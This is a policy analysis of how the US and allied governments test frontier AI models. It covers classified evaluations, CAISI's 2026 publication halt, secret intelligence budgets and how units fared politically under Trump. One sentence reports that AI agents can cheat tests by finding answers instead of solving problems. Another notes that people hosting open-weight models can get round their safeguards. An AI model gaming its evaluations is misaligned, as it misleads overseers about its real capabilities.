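The US government has several ways to bring in people it cannot hire permanently. Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in 2025, places technologists in federal agencies for limited periods. The June executive order directed OPM to use Tech Force for more cyber security hiring. NSPM-11 directed OPM to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", which Horizon describes as a vetted pool of outside experts the government can call on. Horizon started a fellowship in June 2026 to move experienced people into federal offices quickly.

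A short tour suits someone who does not want a government career, but the wait for a clearance uses up much of it. A recruit on a two-year tour who spends eight months on unclassified work while waiting has 16 months left for classified work. The Reserve could solve this if "vetted" means that members already have clearances. Those clearances would need upkeep, because a clearance normally lapses about two years after its holder leaves a cleared job. If "vetted" only means that someone has checked members' qualifications, the delay would begin when the government called them.

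Under a 1970 law, universities, non-profits and state governments can lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable to four. Companies, which employ most of the people who understand frontier models, cannot use this scheme. They can send staff as contractors instead, if the staff have clearances and the company's premises and ownership pass a security review.

Tech Force began with a target of about 1,000 recruits across the whole government, most of whom would presumably work on ordinary government software. There does not seem to be a public count of how many have gone to work on AI in a security agency, or of the Reserve's members. The clearest figure for outside experts inside such an agency is still the half a dozen or so Anthropic engineers reportedly at the NSA, whom the company sent to help staff use its product.

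### Who can check a classified result

Scientists check each other's work by reading the method, examining the data and repeating the experiment. When a test is classified, only people with security clearance whose jobs require the information can do any of this. There may be very few of them, and they may work for the same agency.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do something beyond what they could manage without it. Suppose 10 of 50 volunteers complete a task without a model, and 17 of another 50 complete it with one. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +31 points, so the model may have made no difference. A minister who hears only that "the model provides uplift" cannot know this, and neither can an outside expert who never sees the numbers.

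Tests of agents are even harder to check. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, points out that an agent asked to book a flight may make a serious mistake on the way and still end up with the right booking. Only a record of every step would reveal the mistake. Agents can also cheat, for example by finding the answer instead of solving the problem, as an article on the research blog listed on NIST's home page for CAISI discusses. In a classified hacking test, the step-by-step record would reveal the secret tasks, which makes the evidence reviewers need most the hardest to release.

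Developers have a similar problem. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, reads the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If the director agrees, the NSA can explain the details only to the company's cleared staff, who cannot repeat them to the engineers who would retrain the model. Most of those engineers are uncleared and work on ordinary computers. They might learn that the model is too good at one kind of attack without learning which tasks showed it, and could then restrict the model too much or fix the wrong thing. The nuclear classifier described earlier avoided this problem because the government's experts wrote unclassified warning signs for Anthropic to use.

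The originating agency's markings determine which allies can receive its classified findings. An American report can be for Americans only, for the Five Eyes, or for a longer list of countries, and someone has to rewrite it before it goes to anyone else. Civilian bodies can publish their findings. CAISI founded an international network of government testing bodies in November 2024, and NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists its ten members. Only four are in the Five Eyes. The other six (France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union) can use the network's published advice on testing without an intelligence agreement with Washington, but that advice does not show what a particular model can do.

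### A result that is useful only if shared

CAISI's assessment found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Anthropic can monitor how people use Opus 4.6 and cut off a customer who attacks someone, but nobody can do that with GLM-5.2 because users run it on their own machines. NIST (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

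UK AISI had already reported that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in its simulated attack on a company network. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that any criminal could now download a tool able to get about halfway through an attack on a poorly defended network. That gives a hospital's security manager a good reason to install updates sooner. CAISI also published a chart of American and Chinese models over time, on a scale where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks would solve about 64% of them after a gain of 100 points, and 91% after a gain of 400. The chart includes margins of error, so readers can see how certain the gap between the countries is.

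If CAISI had kept the assessment secret, the warning would not have reached hospitals, banks and software firms, because hardly any of their staff have clearances. Attackers could still have downloaded GLM-5.2 and tried it themselves.

### The June 2026 halt

By the time CAISI finished that assessment, the White House had told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order on frontier models. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to halt publication while the administration put the order into effect. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

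The only reason reported for the instruction was the order's implementation, but some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and called AI policy a "whole-of-government effort", without explaining the halt. The previous month, the White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre kept testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies.

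Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June, and his office published the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that publishing findings lets other researchers build on them, and that CAISI's public work on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which leaves officials free to withhold whatever they consider sensitive.

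### What has appeared since

NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. The letter may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it did. The assessment, a critical look at a Chinese model, was the kind of work Budd had used as his example. It compared GLM-5.2 with American models, but those models had been on the market for months.

| Date, 2026 | Publication | New results on models? |
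|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Yes, on a Chinese open-weight model |
| 16 October | Practices for incidents in training and testing, with the NSA and CISA | No |
| 28 October | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made with Scale AI | Yes, but Scale ran the tests and reported them |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on uplift studies | No |

CAISI has kept publishing advice. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October practices, which also carry the NSA's name, the first government effort to tell designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of AI agents. NIST also reported on a workshop about responding to AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants wanted responders to have access to useful evidence from the systems involved. NIST's *Towards Best Practices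 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) says the November draft is open for comment until 22 February, so outsiders can help decide how the government should measure uplift even if they never see the measurements.

By December, CAISI had only partly resumed publishing model evaluations. On 24 November the assessment of GLM-5.2 was the only item in the news section of its home page, and no assessment of a new American model appears to have followed the halt. Congress was still asking about the missing reports in August, two months after Budd's letter. AP reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, since the centre published an assessment in July and guidance in October, but it is nearly true of tests of American models.

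The reported reason for the halt is also weaker now. Officials wanted the pause while they implemented the order, but they finished the testing framework at the start of August. Implementation could arguably include the testing itself, but the pause would then have no obvious end. CAISI says it leads "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities, so classification alone would not explain its silence. Unclassified work can still be confidential, especially when a developer has lent the centre an unreleased model.

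### The case for secrecy

Testers should keep some of what they produce private, starting with the tasks, which are of little use once models have trained on them. When a model finds a real flaw in widely used software during a test, the test produces instructions for attacking that software. Test cases based on the methods of a foreign intelligence service could reveal to that service what the NSA knows about it. Even a score published without any other detail might help a criminal choose between two models.

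The Pentagon has used a broader version of this argument. In August its office for independent weapons testing removed all its public reports from its website, including some that had been there for years. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics were sceptical, partly because the Pentagon had already cut the office's staff by about 74%. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, replied that publishing the reports helps ensure serious faults get fixed before they hurt service members.

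The official's argument is stronger for weapons than for commercial AI models. An enemy cannot buy an American missile and test it, but anyone can subscribe to a released model and measure how well it hacks. The argument is stronger for models that a developer has not yet released, or has released only to selected customers. Thieves could use those models' scores to decide what is worth stealing, and the developer also has commercial reasons to keep the scores secret.

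Most of the other dangers come from particular details, which testers can leave out. They can withhold details of a software flaw until the maker has issued a fix, as security researchers usually do. They can also publish test scores but withhold the questions, as Scale did with DualChem. FedScoop reported that Scale's researchers found models no more likely to refuse a question when its risks were high and its benefits low. A developer can act on that without seeing any of the 600 questions. A different division of NIST runs a programme of tests on sequestered data, which started with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). NIST (2026) promises that developers will learn how their models score against others on the same data.

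The NSA could similarly publish its hacking benchmark's task categories, the number of tasks in each, the computing allowed per attempt and a range of scores for each model once it is on sale. Readers would still have to trust that the tasks were good, as they do with DualChem, but they could compare the results with UK AISI's and ask about any disagreements.

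## Measuring AI capacity when budgets and staff numbers are secret

The US and British governments do not publish the budget or staff numbers of AI units inside their intelligence agencies, only totals for all the agencies together. A few allies publish a total for a single agency. Even if the NSA published scores from its hacking benchmark, outsiders would not know how many people had produced them or what the work had cost.

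### What governments disclose

The United States funds intelligence through two programmes. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) pays for intelligence for policymakers and covers the CIA and most of the NSA. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) pays for intelligence that supports forces in the field. Congress gave the NIP $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, and the MIP received $30.9 billion.

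A 2007 law requires the US director of national intelligence to publish the total for the National Intelligence Program (NIP) within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The law does not require figures for particular agencies or programmes (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and the Pentagon publishes the Military Intelligence Program total voluntarily. In *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), the director's office ruled out publishing any other classified NIP figures.

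These totals are too broad to show even a very large AI programme. The NIP request for 2027 was $81.9 billion, the same as for 2026, and the $9 billion chip plan became public a month later. If the 2027 request included the whole $9 billion, the rest of the programme would get $72.9 billion, $5.2 billion less than the NIP's entire 2026 budget. That seems unlikely, but the plan could be spread over several years or funded outside the NIP. The MIP request rose from $33.6 billion to $50.0 billion, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives only the total.

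In Britain, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ share one budget, the Single Intelligence Account. HM Treasury's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025) reports that they spent £5.21 billion in the year to March 2025, including £1.70 billion on staff. Each agency prepares full accounts, but the government keeps them secret on national security grounds. The agencies spent £460 million less than Parliament had approved. That gap is more than seven times UK AISI's annual budget, so a substantial AI programme could start or end without noticeably changing the total.

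Comparing years can also mislead. The £4.54 billion plan for 2025–26 leaves out depreciation and transfers between departments, which earlier totals include, so the apparent 13% cut is not a like-for-like comparison.

Australia and New Zealand publish budget figures for their signals intelligence agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2025) list A$2.48 billion for the agency in 2025–26, including A$725 million for employees, but mark average staffing as "nfp" (not for publication). If an employee costs between A$150,000 and A$200,000 a year, the agency would have roughly 3,600 to 4,800 of them. New Zealand's GCSB (2025) reported spending NZ$288 million of the NZ$385 million it had available in the year to June 2025.

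Britain has done the reverse of Australia, publishing GCHQ's headcount through a parliamentary committee but not its budget. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that GCHQ had 7,082 full-time equivalent staff in the year to March 2022, down from 7,181 a year earlier. None of these figures counts AI staff separately.

### The one detailed check

Outsiders can almost never check their estimates of secret budgets. They could in August 2013, when the Washington Post published parts of the American intelligence budget that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The 178-page summary set out a request for $52.6 billion for 16 agencies with 107,035 employees, according to the Post's story, reprinted in the Press Herald.

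CNN Money estimated the NSA's budget at about $10 billion that June, and the leaked figure was $10.8 billion, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013) pointed out. The estimate was only about 7% too low. The CIA, by contrast, requested $14.7 billion, or 28% of the total, according to The Hill's *CIA gets growing chunk of $53B 'black budget' for intelligence*, and the Post reported that this was far more than outsiders had thought.

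Even the good estimate was too rough to help work out a small unit's budget. It was off by $800 million, 80 times CAISI's annual budget. An analyst who estimated the NSA's current budget with the same error could not tell whether its AI Security Center receives $5 million or $500 million.

The leak is also an imperfect check. Its figures were a budget request, and automatic spending cuts later reduced that year's NIP to $49.0 billion, according to ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*. The Post withheld about 90% of the document. Some published figures were quite detailed, such as $387 million for open-source intelligence (intelligence from publicly available material), but even that is probably much more than an agency would spend on testing AI models. The AI Security Center did not exist until ten years later.

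### Indirect evidence

Without budgets, analysts have to work from traces that the agencies leave in public.

Job advertisements show which skills an agency wants, where it wants them and sometimes what it will pay. But an agency that cannot fill a post may advertise it repeatedly, so a rise in advertisements could mean that a unit is growing or that it is failing to recruit. The Record's article on GCHQ's shrinking headcount mentions more than 200 unfilled roles. Intelligence agencies also keep the wording vague, so a "data scientist" might test frontier models or sort intercepted messages. Staff sent by developers or contractors do not appear in the advertisements.

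Procurement records show what an agency has agreed to buy from outsiders. They often give the maximum value of a contract, as with the Pentagon's agreements of up to $200 million with four AI developers, but the agency may spend much less. Secret contracts are missing, including the NSA's contract for Anthropic's models. An agency can also get AI models through a general cloud contract that does not mention them.

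Research papers and patents are good evidence that somebody at an agency, or somebody it pays, can do that kind of work. CSE's researchers clearly understand machine learning, since scientists around the world use their UMAP algorithm. An absence of papers is much weaker evidence that an agency lacks the skill, because secret agencies publish little of their research and academics they fund may publish under a university's name. Patents can take decades to appear, as American law lets the government hold them back for national security reasons. In 2000 the US patent office granted a cipher patent that the codebreaker William Friedman had applied for in 1933. Patents also cover new inventions, so they reveal little about an agency's ability to test models, which mostly requires careful use of known methods.

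Guidance signed by several agencies shows which subjects they follow and which partners they can agree with. As with CSE's joint publications, it is poor evidence of who did the work. Counting only the documents an agency led would be fairer, though agencies do not always say which one led.

Oversight reports come from people who have seen the secret material. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, examines the spending and administration of seven organisations, including GCHQ, and the GCHQ headcount comes from one of its reports. These reports can appear late. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) came out in December 2025, when LASR was already a year old. Audit reports are faster but narrower. In October 2025 the head of the National Audit Office gave the British agencies' accounts for the previous year a clean opinion, which shows that the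 agencies kept within the spending limits Parliament had set but not whether the money bought any expertise in AI.

Testimony shows what an agency's leaders regard as its job. They often testify while asking for money, so they have reason to stress both how skilled their staff are and how much more they need. The frankest answers may come in private, such as Plattner's admission to German members of parliament that the BSI relied on its foreign counterparts.

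Developers know which agencies have had access to their models and on what terms. The first public sign of a review under the June order, for example, came from OpenAI. But developers choose what to disclose, and a company that wants foreign customers may prefer not to publicise its dealings with an American spy agency. The NSA could have tested Google's or Meta's models without either company mentioning it.

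Finished work that requires rare skills is stronger evidence than any of these. The NNSA could not have written warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier without people who understood both nuclear weapons and the questions someone might ask a chatbot about them. An analyst still has to connect the work to the right unit. The NSA's assessment of weak cryptography in December 2026 needed skilled codebreakers, but the agency employed them long before it set up its AI Security Center.

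### How much of the total would be enough?

Dividing a civilian institute's budget by a disclosed total gives the share of that total an agency would need to spend on evaluation to match the institute.

| Disclosed or leaked total | Civilian budget to match | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Program, fiscal 2026: $78.1bn | CAISI: $10m | 0.013% |
| NSA, fiscal 2013 request: $10.8bn | CAISI: $10m | 0.09% |
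| NSA, fiscal 2013 request: $10.8bn | UK AISI: about $80m | 0.7% |
| UK Single Intelligence Account, 2024–25: £5.21bn | UK AISI: about £61m | 1.2% |
| Australian Signals Directorate, 2025–26: A$2.48bn | Australian institute: A$29.9m | 1.2% |

The Australian share is an overestimate if the institute's A$29.9 million has to cover several years. A similar calculation for staff puts UK AISI's roughly 100 people at about 1.4% of GCHQ's 2022 headcount.

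All of these agencies could probably find the money, but the calculation gives only the share of its budget an agency would have to spend, not the share it does spend. If the AI Security Center receives between 0.001% and 0.1% of a budget the size of the NSA's in 2013, it has between $108,000 and $10.8 million. At $400,000 a year per specialist, including equipment and overheads, that would pay for between a quarter of one person and 27 people. The centre's publications rule out the bottom of that range, but no public information rules out 27 people or several times that number.

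Even knowing a unit's exact budget would not be enough to measure its capacity. A security unit at the NSA that spent as much as CAISI might do less testing, because it would also have to pay for secure premises and for recruits waiting months for a clearance. Or it might do more, because the agency's other budgets already cover the buildings, some of the computers and the collection of intelligence on foreign hackers.

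### What outsiders know about four bodies

Each of the five parts of capacity can be marked public, inferable or unknown, depending on the evidence. A part is public if an official, a company or a news organisation has published a figure or a clear account of it, inferable if public facts support a rough conclusion, and unknown if they do not.

| Body | Staff | Money | Computing power | Access to models | Influence on decisions |
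|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferable: the NSA has used Mythos, and OpenAI submitted Astra for review | Inferable: the NSA's director can designate models, but no designation is public |
| CAISI | Inferable: $10m would pay for at most 40 people on top federal salaries | Public: up to $10m a year | Inferable: enough to test large open-weight models | Public: agreements with leading developers, though not its current tests | Inferable: the June order gave its parent agency a consulting role |
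| UK AISI | Public: roughly 100 | Public: about $80m a year | Inferable: ministers promised priority on national supercomputers | Public: tests of Mythos and Gemini 4 Argon | Inferable: the NCSC and Australia have relied on its tests |
| LASR | Inferable: ten Oxford doctoral students, plus partners' staff | Public: £8.22m at launch | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the AI Security Center's cells is marked "public". Its entries for access and influence are also based on what is known about the NSA as a whole, because the agency has not said which of its units tests commercial models under the June order. The centre's role in Cyber Command's task force is publicly known, but its role in the benchmark is a reasonable guess.

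LASR's entry for money is incomplete. Its funding came from the Integrated Security Fund, whose cyber and technology portfolio handled £118 million in 2024–25, according to HM Treasury. The Treasury does not break that sum down by project, so readers cannot tell whether LASR received anything after its launch.

CAISI's staff entry of 40 is an inference and could be wrong. The centre could have more people if other parts of NIST lend it staff, and it must have fewer if it buys a lot of computing.

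### How comparisons between governments go wrong

Most published comparisons of governments leave out secret units. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranked 188 governments on 40 indicators in the 2024 edition of its Government AI Readiness Index. The index used public data, mainly to assess whether governments were ready to use AI in public services, and was not designed to measure whether they could test a frontier model. The same year, Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared the first civilian institutes, including the British and American ones. Because their comparison covered only civilian institutes, it excluded the AI Security Center.

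A comparison of civilian institutes' budgets can mislead readers who treat it as a ranking of state capacity. For example, one country might spend $100 million a year on testing models, all through a civilian institute, while another spends $30 million through its institute and $120 million through a secret unit. In a comparison of institutes, the first country would appear to spend more than three times as much as the second, when it actually spends a third less. No standard correction would fix this, because the hidden share differs from country to country and outsiders don't know what it is.

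Two governments with identical staff could also get very different scores because they arrange their agencies differently. France and Germany put their cyber agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, inside their civilian institutes, so a comparison of institutes includes those agencies' skills. It would leave out the evaluation work of Canada's CSE, which is separate from the Canadian institute.

The same mistake can distort estimates of how capacity changes over time. Someone who measured American capacity by counting published evaluations would have concluded that it collapsed in June 2026, when the White House halted CAISI's publications, although the centre was still testing models and the NSA was building a benchmark.

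Counting the security agencies' whole budgets would overstate their AI capacity, since nearly all of that money pays for other things. A better comparison would give each country a range. The lower end would include only what is public, and the upper end would add a plausible allowance for secret units. The American range would be so wide that it might overlap with Britain's, in which case there would not be enough evidence to rank the two countries.

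### What agencies could publish safely

Officials once defended keeping the total intelligence budget secret, but later accepted its publication. In 1996 Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the director of central intelligence that nobody had properly explained why the budget was secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that each agency's total be published along with the combined total. Congress adopted only the recommendation to publish the combined total.

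The 2013 leak is some evidence that publishing agency totals would do little harm. Nick Schwellenbach (2013), in *Whistleblower Reveals U.S. Spy Agencies' Secret Budget*, thought the pages the Washington Post published did not seem to contain anything sensitive. But the Post had consulted intelligence officials before publishing and withheld most of the document. Outsiders also cannot know what foreign intelligence services learned from the totals.

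For an AI unit, a useful disclosure could be quite small:

- the number of staff in broad bands, such as fewer than 25, 25 to 99, 100 to 299, and 300 or more;
- the number of models the unit tested in the past year, and how many the NSA's director designated as covered frontier models;
- the rough division of AI spending between use, protection and evaluation.

Publishing figures in bands would hide the small changes that might reveal a new project. It would be hard to argue that bands are more sensitive than the whole-agency headcounts that Britain and Canada have published. Australia publishes its agency's budget but not its headcount. Close allies with similar secrets disagree about which number is dangerous to publish, which suggests that neither is.

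US intelligence agencies already publish some counts of their secret work. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) include the release of an annual statistical report on how the agencies use their surveillance powers. They could publish a similar count of the AI models they test.

Small counts can reveal which model an agency has designated, because only a few companies build frontier models. If the NSA reported one designation in a year when one company had announced an unusually strong hacking model, everybody would guess which model it was. The agency could wait a year before publishing, or report "fewer than five". Counts also give an agency that starts to care about them a reason to run ten superficial tests instead of one thorough test. Publishing a range for the staff time spent on each test would make this harder.

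The division of spending between using AI and testing it is the most sensitive of the three, because it could show a rival how much the agency relies on AI in its own operations. It would also be the most informative, since almost every large American figure combines the two. An agency that objected could publish only the share that goes to testing.

If even bands would reveal too much, an auditor with the right clearances could publicly answer a question about capacity without giving any numbers. Britain's auditor already does something similar when it publishes an opinion on accounts that the public may not read. An auditor could report, for example, whether the AI Security Center has enough qualified staff to test every model that developers submit within the 30 days the June order allows.

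## Political insulation: what happened to US civilian and security units from 2025

Supporters of the security route claim that units inside intelligence and defence agencies survive changes of government better than civilian institutes do. Political insulation here means how well a unit keeps its leader, staff, money, mandate and freedom to publish when the government or its policy changes. A unit can keep some of these and lose others. President Trump's return to office on 20 January 2025 is the best test so far, because every American unit went through it at the same time.

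### The civilian institute after the inauguration

The AI Safety Institute was an obvious target because Biden officials had created it. On his first day, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had set much of its work. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director and a former economic adviser to Biden, left in early February. Later that month, news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary staff. Many of the institute's staff were on probation because it was barely a year old.

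CAISI kept more of its staff than those reports suggested. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article on the AI policy news site Transformer, reported that the centre was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined under Biden. Its $10 million in annual funding also continued, and a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology, spread over two years, brought its 2026 total to about $15 million.

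Testing continued after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies could take part. CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions, and the new terms allowed testing in classified settings.

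NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement, kept "safety" in its name until May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the renamed group's six teams works on the bias and limitations of generative tools, a subject missing from CAISI's own brief.

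In its first 15 months under Trump, the civilian institute lost its director, its name and some of its subject matter, but kept its budget and its access to models.

### The NSA's year without a permanent director

Trump dismissed Gen. Timothy Haugh, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, on 3 April 2025. Haugh was a little over a year into a traditionally three-year term, according to The Record's *Haugh fired from leadership of NSA, Cyber Command*. Wendy Noble, his civilian deputy, had to move to a post in the Pentagon.

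Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, had spoken to Trump the day before. Trump acknowledged that she had made recommendations but said the decisions were his own. Myre (2025), reporting for NPR, quoted Loomer's complaints that Biden had nominated Noble and that Noble had promoted diversity programmes. Neither complaint was about how well the agency did its work.

The administration had an acting director in place within hours, The Hill reported, but took 11 months to install a permanent one. Several posts between the director and the AI Security Center also changed hands.

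| Post | Acting or announced holders | Permanent holder |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Lt. Gen. William Hartman, acting from April 2025 | Gen. Joshua Rudd, March 2026 |
| Deputy director | Sheila Thomas, acting from April 2025; Joe Francescon, announced in August 2025 | Tim Kosiba, January 2026 |
| Head of the cyber security directorate | Greg Smithberger, then David Imbordino, both acting | Imbordino, June 2026 |
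| Head of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Not public | Bruce Jones, June 2026 |

The NSA's leadership was unsettled. *National Security Agency Announces Mr. Joseph “Joe” Francescon* (NSA, 2025) introduced Francescon as the 21st deputy director, with the president's approval. Five months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Tim Kosiba Named NSA Deputy Director*, the agency also introduced Kosiba as the 21st deputy director, so Francescon apparently never took up the job. The Record's *New names surface for NSA director, other top jobs at spy agency* noted that the first acting head of the cyber security directorate was about to retire.

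The NSA also lost thousands of career staff after the administration pressed it to shrink, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*, which called the period one of the more chaotic years in the agency's history. But the Brennan Center wrote that the NSA had largely escaped steep cuts. Both can be true because the agency is so large. Its headcount is secret, but outsiders often guess 30,000 to 40,000, in which case losing 2,000 people would cut staff by 5–7%.

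### What happened inside the AI Security Center

The AI Security Center's leadership seems to have been more stable in 2025 than the leadership above it. Tahira Mammen, a mathematician who joined the NSA in 2005, became the centre's acting chief in December 2023, according to *Tahira Mammen*, a profile by INSA, an association of intelligence professionals. FedScoop's *Tahira Mammen*, an undated profile that was online in December 2025, still listed her as its head. By then Haugh and Noble had left their posts, and the head of the directorate above her probably had too. It is unclear who led the centre by late 2026.

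The centre also kept publishing guidance through the turmoil. It released its paper on AI data security seven weeks after Haugh's dismissal and joined in issuing the advice on industrial control systems in December 2025, while the agency still had an acting director. A small staff could produce two documents in 11 months, so this output is poor evidence that the centre kept its people.

The centre's mandate hardly changed. In September 2024 a Pentagon news article described it as the NSA's focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. In autumn 2026 the NSA listed the centre's tasks as countering weaknesses in AI systems, working with industry, and developing and promoting good security practice. The 2024 work on classified tests lost its formal basis when Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, but Trump's own orders gave the agency more to do on the same subject.

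The centre's staff numbers and budget are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether either has been cut. Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, told a conference in May 2026 that the centre was at the forefront of the agency's work. This is only weak evidence that it has enough money, because executives also say such things about underfunded units.

### CISA's losses

CISA falls between the two groups. It belongs to a civilian department, Homeland Security, and does no spying, but its whole job is cyber security. If a security mission were enough to protect an agency, CISA should have done well.

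CISA suffered the worst cuts of any body discussed here. It lost about a third of its staff, and the administration forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. It has not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office. In 2026 the White House proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget of under $3 billion.

Trump had a particular grievance against CISA. In November 2020 he dismissed its first director, Chris Krebs, who had publicly vouched for the security of the election Trump had just lost. Many Republicans later accused the agency of policing speech in its work on election disinformation. Congress created CISA by statute in 2018, so a president cannot simply abolish it, but that did not protect the agency, because the law did not fix how many people it should employ.

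The June 2026 order added to CISA's responsibilities while the agency was shrinking, giving it a share of the new testing and defence work. CISA also continued to take public positions, joining the NSA and the FBI on 8 September in accusing Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation on an industrial scale.

### The shift after Mythos

Within two months of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the balance between the civilian and security sides had shifted more than in the previous 15 months under the same president.

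The White House's first move against the civilian side was to remove Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI in April. Transformer reported that the removal stemmed partly from the administration's antipathy to Anthropic. Chris Fall was running the centre by early May but had left by November. The centre stopped publishing model assessments in June.

Other officials stepped in. According to Horizon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the Mythos announcement, and the national cyber director's office reportedly wrote much of the June order.

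There is only weak evidence that the NSA's technical staff replaced CAISI's as the people the White House listened to, even though that order favoured the NSA over NIST. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the government restricted them in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what they could do, but Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the decision. It names Bessent, Susie Wiles (the White House chief of staff), David Sacks and several business leaders as influences on the decision, but nobody from CAISI or the NSA.

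### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of Claude began before Mythos, and Anthropic's "supply chain risk" label dates from February 2026. The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems, but Anthropic is an American company whose models the Pentagon had been using. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

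The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Mythos with Wiles's permission, and parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 when the White House restricted that model in June. RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), a conservative site's summary of another outlet's report, describes the agency as getting round a Pentagon ban, which makes it sound more independent than it was.

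In the same quarrel, Burns lost the leadership of the civilian centre, partly because of a past job at Anthropic, while the NSA could go on using Mythos. The NSA had an operational need that powerful people wanted to meet. CAISI's usefulness was harder to see, because it informed officials about models, and officials who had already made up their minds could do without that information.

This is an advantage for security agencies, but it protects their use of AI more than their judgement of it. Wiles granted the exemption so that the NSA could keep using Mythos. It would not have protected an NSA tester who found the model unsafe to deploy.

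### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton had been director of national intelligence for two months when Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. He is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The previous AI coordinator, Sacks, was a venture capitalist who had left in March.

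The Force is less of an intelligence body than its chairman's job suggests. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None is from the NSA or the Commerce Department. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. Under its charter, it is to review the risks of AI, examine how companies report breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under its existing legal powers.

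The Force first met on 15 October. The next day, Clayton told CNBC that companies and the government both needed to be wary of espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). Two days before the meeting, prosecutors had announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and said it would work with Clayton.

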